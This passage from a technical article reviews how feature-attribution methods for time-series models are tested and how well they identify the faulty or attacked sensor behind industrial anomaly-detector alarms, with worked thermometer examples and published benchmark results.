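$$z(\alpha)=\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x$$

where $M$ is 1 for the chosen readings and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The score of a reading is its average over the random choices that include it.

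Jang and colleagues argue that these windows are less likely to be out of distribution because they are closer to the original. They are closer in simple distance, but they can break constraints that the standard path satisfies. The standard path keeps the two thermometers equal. If TIMING selects only the second thermometer, its path runs from (2, 0) to (2, 2), and every point before the last is off-manifold. In a real signal, scaling one segment also creates jumps at its edges.

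For the model $6x_1-5x_2$, the change of path makes no difference to the scores, because the path matters only where a model's sensitivity varies.

TIMING also lacks a useful property of standard integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output at the real window and the output at the baseline. TIMING's scores need not add up to any particular value.

To compare the methods, Jang and colleagues removed readings one at a time in order of importance and added up the absolute changes in the output. Using absolute changes keeps a rise and a fall from cancelling out, as they can in a simple before-and-after comparison. On a task of predicting deaths in intensive care, replacing the removed readings with zeros gave a total of 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.366 for TIMING. Replacing them with averages gave 0.172 and 0.177. The gains were larger on some other datasets,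 such as one from boilers, where the total rose from 0.752 to 1.578 with zeros and from 0.759 to 1.259 with averages.

These results don't show that TIMING is less affected by unnatural inputs. The test itself replaces readings with zeros or averages and counts every jump in the output as importance. A ranking could therefore score well by finding the readings whose replacement changes the output most, even when spoofing causes the change.

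### Data with known causes

Synthetic data, like the signals with planted features that Baer and colleagues used, let researchers check an attribution without removing anything.

Jang and colleagues did this with Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset. ContraLSP, a method that learns which readings to mask, identified the true causes well, with a precision score of 0.970 and a recall score of 0.851. TIMING had a similar precision score, 0.926, but its recall score was only 0.434. In the removal test, however, TIMING scored higher, with 0.208 compared with 0.158 for ContraLSP.

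As Jang and colleagues point out, a model doesn't have to use the readings that generated the answer. It might use only some of them, or something else that is correlated. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting a feature that is the only difference between the classes, because an accurate model then has to use at least part of it. They can also write the model's formula themselves, so they know how it uses each input, but this doesn't settle which definition of importance is right.

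*GRAIL* used a dataset with three fixed facts whose roles were known in advance: a shortcut to the answer, an informative fact and a distractor. Their average contributions were 0.50, 0.39 and 0.06, and only the distractor's was indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the method can detect a distractor, although it comes from just 30 examples.

Expert annotations on real data are a weaker substitute. Cardiologists recognise an enlarged left ventricle mainly from the QRS complex. When the researchers ranked age alongside the waves for a model of this condition, age came first in 62.5% of 40 examples, and the share in which the expected wave came first fell from 57.5% to 32.5%. The model's output also changed substantially when they changed only the age, so an attribution that followed the cardiologists would have been wrong about this model.

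This kind of evidence is harder to find for forecasting. Zheng and colleagues make their main comparisons on real data, where the true causes are unknown, so their scores depend entirely on removing inputs.

### A procedure for testing a deployed model

An analyst should first write down the question, because it determines which replacement values to use. The table lists three questions about the model $6x_1-5x_2$ when both thermometers read 2.

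| Question | Replacement for the second reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the second thermometer fails and sends zero? | Zero | The output changes from 2 to 12 |
| Does the second reading add anything to the first? | A value that occurs when the first reads 2 | The output stays at 2 |
| Could a new model do without the second thermometer? | Any constant, followed by retraining | The new model makes no errors |

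If the model normalises each window, the treatment of the mean and standard deviation also depends on the question. Zheng and colleagues keep both at their original values during removal so that deleting one patch doesn't rescale the others. This is sensible for measuring importance, but in a fault test the analyst should recompute them, because a real fault would distort them too.

To assess importance in normal use, the next step is to test the attribution with at least two different kinds of replacement, such as a generated segment and a segment from another real window. Zero and the mean are both flat fills, so agreement between them adds little. The same test should include a random ranking and a ranking by how much each replacement changes the input. A method that can't beat both has not been shown to find anything specific to the model.

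Before interpreting the scores, the analyst should check whether the altered windows are realistic. The analyst can train a separate classifier to distinguish them from real windows and measure its AUROC on new examples. A value near 0.5 suggests the altered windows are realistic if the classifier can detect small inconsistencies, including those between channels. The check should cover each removal level, since a fill that works for 5% of a window may fail for half of it. If a generator produces the fill, the analyst can also hide parts of real windows and test whether the true readings fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should.

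Analysts need to report results separately for each class, because one class can account for nearly all of the degradation score. Even within a class, an average can mislead. Wei and colleagues replaced the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, ranked highest. The average relative fall in the model's score was 0.66, but the score barely changed in two of the four windows they show. They add that a small fall can mean either that the attribution is poor or that the window is far from the boundary between classes, so the analyst should check such windows individually before concluding that the attribution is poor.

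If two replacement operators rank features differently and only one produces realistic windows, the analyst can discount the other's ranking as a measure of how the model normally uses those features. If both produce realistic windows, they may be measuring different things. For example, one may measure the effect of a segment's whole level, and the other the effect of its departure from normal. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, so it is better to report both, along with the replacement used for each.

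## Can an explanation identify the faulty or attacked sensor?

In the tests described so far, an analyst alters an ordinary window. But plant operators often want an explanation of a window that is already abnormal, because an alarm has gone off and they need to know which of fifty instruments to inspect. The training data contained few or no such windows, so the model's output and any attribution computed from it depend partly on chance details of training.

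Plausible replacement values are also harder to find, because the readings left in place may be false. Suppose two thermometers on one pipe read 2 and 0 because the second is stuck. Changing the second reading to match the first gives (2, 2), and changing the first to match the second gives (0, 0). Both pairs are equally normal, so either change would stop the alarm, and both thermometers get the same score.

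Researchers do have one advantage here. When they stage an attack on a test plant, they know which component they manipulated.

### How a detector raises an alarm

An industrial control system reads a plant's sensors and sends commands to its actuators, such as pumps and valves. Records of attacks are rare, so engineers usually train an anomaly detector on normal operation only. The model receives the recent history of all $m$ channels and predicts the next value of each. The detector then averages the squared errors:

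$$e_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_{t,j}-\hat x_{t,j})^2$$

where $x_{t,j}$ is the actual value of channel $j$ at time $t$ and $\hat x_{t,j}$ the prediction. If $e_t$ exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

The simplest attribution ranks each channel by its squared error. Older monitoring systems use the $Q$ statistic in much the same way. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes the "contribution plot", which assigns the fault to the variable that contributes most to the alarm score.

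### How one false reading affects other channels

Suppose three thermometers, A, B and C, sit along a pipe that stays at 20 degrees. A model predicts each one from the previous minute's readings:

$$\hat A=0.8A+0.1B+0.1C,\qquad \hat B=A,\qquad \hat C=\tfrac12(A+B)$$

The weights in each formula add up to 1, so all three predictions are perfect as long as the thermometers agree and the temperature is steady. Then A's reading jumps to 26 and stays there, although the pipe is still at 20.

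| Thermometer | Reading | Prediction, first minute | Squared error | Prediction, second minute | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 20 | 36 | 24.8 | 1.44 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 26 | 36 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 23 | 9 |

In the first minute, A has the largest error, so the ranking correctly identifies it. In the second minute, B has the largest error and A the smallest, so a technician who followed the ranking would inspect B, a working thermometer.

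Other attribution methods can have the opposite problem. One kind of saliency map multiplies each past reading by the sensitivity of the total error to that reading. If the model's inputs are temperature differences from the normal level of 20, every past reading is zero in the first minute, so all the scores are zero. In the second minute, only A's past reading differs from zero, so A gets the whole score.

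The plant itself can also spread the anomaly. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an incident at SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research, in which an attacker fixed a tank's level reading at a low value. The control system adjusts pumps and valves according to such readings, and the tank overflowed. A constant reading may be easy to predict, while the pumps and flows that respond to it behave unusually. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) distinguishes real faults from apparent ones, because one real fault can make several sensors look faulty.

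### A test on 156 manipulations

Early results for error rankings were encouraging but came from few attacks. One study found the manipulated component among the top few channels in eight out of ten attacks, and another tested only two attacks. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) used 156 manipulations, counting each component separately when an attack changed several. Of these, 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI, a water-distribution test plant, and 89 from a simulated chemical plant.

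The researchers trained three neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) to predict each channel from the previous 50 time steps. They then compared ranking channels by prediction error with eight attribution methods. Of these methods, saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best in a preliminary benchmark. LEMNA fits a simpler model to the detector's responses to altered copies of the input.

The benchmark changed one channel in a window that the model otherwise predicted perfectly. For the CNN on SWaT, the changed channel's average rank was 16.4 by error and 2.6 by saliency map. Fung and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the manipulations that each network detected, using the window available when the alarm went off. Their main score was the manipulated component's rank divided by the number of channels, so lower is better and a random ranking gets about 0.5.

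| Detector | Largest error was correct | Component in top ten by error | Average rank, error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 39% | 68% | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| GRU | 30% | 72% | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.236 |

All three attribution methods did worse than the simple error ranking, despite their success in the benchmark. The error ranking was also much less reliable than the earlier studies suggested. Two statistical detectors that model each channel separately did even worse, ranking the correct component first in only 8% and 18% of detected cases.

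### Why the moment of the alarm matters

About half of the CNN's detections came within 50 steps of the start of the manipulation, when part of the input window still showed normal operation. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.388 in these cases to 0.122 for detections in the next 50 steps and 0.096 for later ones. Saliency maps and SHAP did best in the middle group and got worse again in the last, possibly because other parts of the plant had reacted to the manipulation by then.

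These groups contain different attacks, so timing may not be the only difference between them. Fung and colleagues also computed attributions from a window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM. The error ranking changed little. On manipulations that the CNN had failed to detect, LEMNA's average rank was 0.106, compared with 0.334 for the error ranking.

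When an alarm goes off, operators don't know when the fault or attack started. An engineer who investigates the recording afterwards can try several start times, so these methods are more useful for later analysis than for an immediate response.

### Sensors, valves and slow changes

The best method also depended on the component. With the CNN and windows that began at the start of the manipulation, the average ranks were:

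| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous values | Actuators with categories, such as on/off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Every method struggled with on/off components. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods treat these components' values as continuous. A method may then test the model on a value halfway between on and off, which never occurs in normal use.

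Small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones, and gradual changes were harder than sudden ones. In five simulated cases with the CNN, LEMNA's average rank was 0.117 when a sensor's value changed at once and 0.551, no better than chance, when it moved steadily to the same value. The error ranking only worsened from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases are few, but a slowly drifting sensor produces a similar ramp, so the same problem may occur with ordinary faults.

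The overall averages probably overstate how well LEMNA would perform on real plants. With the CNN, its average rank (lower is better) was 0.070 when an attack changed one component and 0.252 when it changed several. All the simulated cases, which made up more than half of the total, changed only one component.

### Combining the rankings

The error ranking and the attribution methods fail in different cases, so Fung and colleagues added their normalised scores:

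$$s=s_{\text{error}}+\beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}}+s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

For sensors, $\beta$ is 1. For actuators, values between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best with the CNN, and these values give more weight to the two attribution methods. The combination beat each method on its own at most time steps and did best with $\beta=2.5$ and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

For the LSTM on SWaT, the ten highest-ranked components did not include the manipulated one in roughly 20% of attacks when ranked by the combined score and roughly 40% when ranked by error. The combined score's advantage may be smaller at a new plant, because Fung and colleagues found the best weights and delay using the same attacks they reported results on.

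They also asked seven people who work with control systems to rate how useful such lists would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of ten that misses the cause 20% of the time averaged 2.86, and one that misses it 5% of the time averaged 4.29. A later study of operators' views, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), suggests interactive pilot projects to show operators how a model works.

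### Comparing an alarm with similar normal windows

*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) points out that confounding variables and spurious correlations can mislead an attribution even when methods are combined. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, try to reduce such errors with more realistic replacement values. For each sensor, their method searches the normal recordings for windows in which the other sensors behaved much as they do in the abnormal window. It copies that sensor's readings from those windows into the abnormal one and measures how far the anomaly score falls.

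In the second minute of the thermometer example, the squared errors add up to 46.44. To replace A's reading, the method looks for normal windows in which B and C read 20. A also reads 20 in those windows, so inserting this value removes the whole error.

To replace B's reading, the method looks for windows in which A reads 26 and C reads 20, but there are none. The closest windows have all three thermometers at 23, and replacing B's reading with 23 lowers the error by 16.38. The same procedure for C lowers the error by 9.63. A therefore ranks first, although its false reading distorts the search for replacement values for B and C. With only two thermometers, the method would produce the tie described earlier.

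On SWaT, the best version ranked an average of 53.7% of an attack's manipulated components in its top three. ShaTS, which adapts Shapley values to time series, found 39.3%. KernelSHAP found 5.5%, close to the 5.9% (3/51) expected from picking three of the 51 channels at random.

Results for individual attacks differed sharply from the average. The best version ranked every manipulated component in its top three for 17 of 36 attacks, but none of them for 14. The average share ranked there fell from 53.7% to 28.7% when the window grew from 50 time steps to 500.

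Mishra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more realistic replacements. That is plausible, but ShaTS and KernelSHAP also differ from their method in other ways. The most direct test would compare similar normal windows with randomly chosen ones, but they show only one example of this comparison. They also did not test LEMNA or the combined score, so it is unclear whether their method improves on the best result from 2024.

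In a separate trial on a blast furnace, process engineers judged that the method had identified the correct group of sensors for nearly all the anomalies they examined. The paper does not report how many anomalies they examined.

### What an operator can conclude

If replacing a sensor's readings makes the alarm disappear, the alarm depended on those readings. That could be because the sensor is faulty, because it is correctly reporting a real change, or because the model is reacting oddly to an unfamiliar window. A high score is a reason to inspect the sensor, but a low score does not rule out a fault or attack, since even the combined ranking left the manipulated component out of its top ten in about a fifth of the SWaT attacks.

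Identifying the right sensor does not show whether wear or an attack is the cause, because both can produce the same readings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* that explanations of time-series classifiers can be manipulated deliberately, so a convincing explanation is not proof.

### Redundant sensors and physical balances

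When two thermometers disagree, a third can show which one is wrong. If A reads 26 while B and C read 20, the average is 22, and the squared distances from it are 16, 4 and 4. The largest distance points to A, even in the second minute, when the model's prediction errors pointed to B. But if A and B share a power supply and both wrongly read 26, the squared distances are 4, 4 and 16, and the largest now points to C, the only working thermometer.

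Physical balances can help check a sensor that has no duplicate. If 5 cubic metres of water enter a tank in an hour and 3 leave, the tank must gain 2. A level sensor that shows no change contradicts the flow meters. The balance alone is not enough to identify which of the three instruments is wrong, so the operator needs to compare other measurements. If each flow meter agrees with another meter on the same pipe, the level sensor is the most likely to be wrong.

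*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tests this approach on simulated oil wells with 15 instruments. It uses 12 physical relationships, such as the rule that the flows from four wells must add up to the flow in the shared pipe. A classifier then labels each six-hour window as normal, a fault, a weather effect or an attack.

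The classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.579 with raw signals. It was 0.768 when a learned model predicted each sensor from the others, and 0.820 when the predictions came from the physical relationships instead. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing sensors with each other, and the rest came from the physics. The simulated wells also matched the assumed relationships more closely than real wells would.

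Waiting also improved the classifier's accuracy, from 42% of attacks labelled correctly when the alarm went off to 73% six hours later. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore recommend treating the first label as provisional. The physical relationships also need to be fitted to each site. When the researchers moved the system unchanged to a new simulated site, it labelled every alarm as an attack and macro-F1 fell to 0.15. Refitting the relationships on normal data from the new site raised macro-F1 to 0.83.

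A redundant reading is useful against an attack only if the attacker cannot change it too. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports attacks on US water and energy systems in which operators' screens showed manipulated data. If two sensors send their readings through the same compromised equipment, their agreement is weak evidence that the readings are correct. A gauge that someone reads at the tank is a more independent check.
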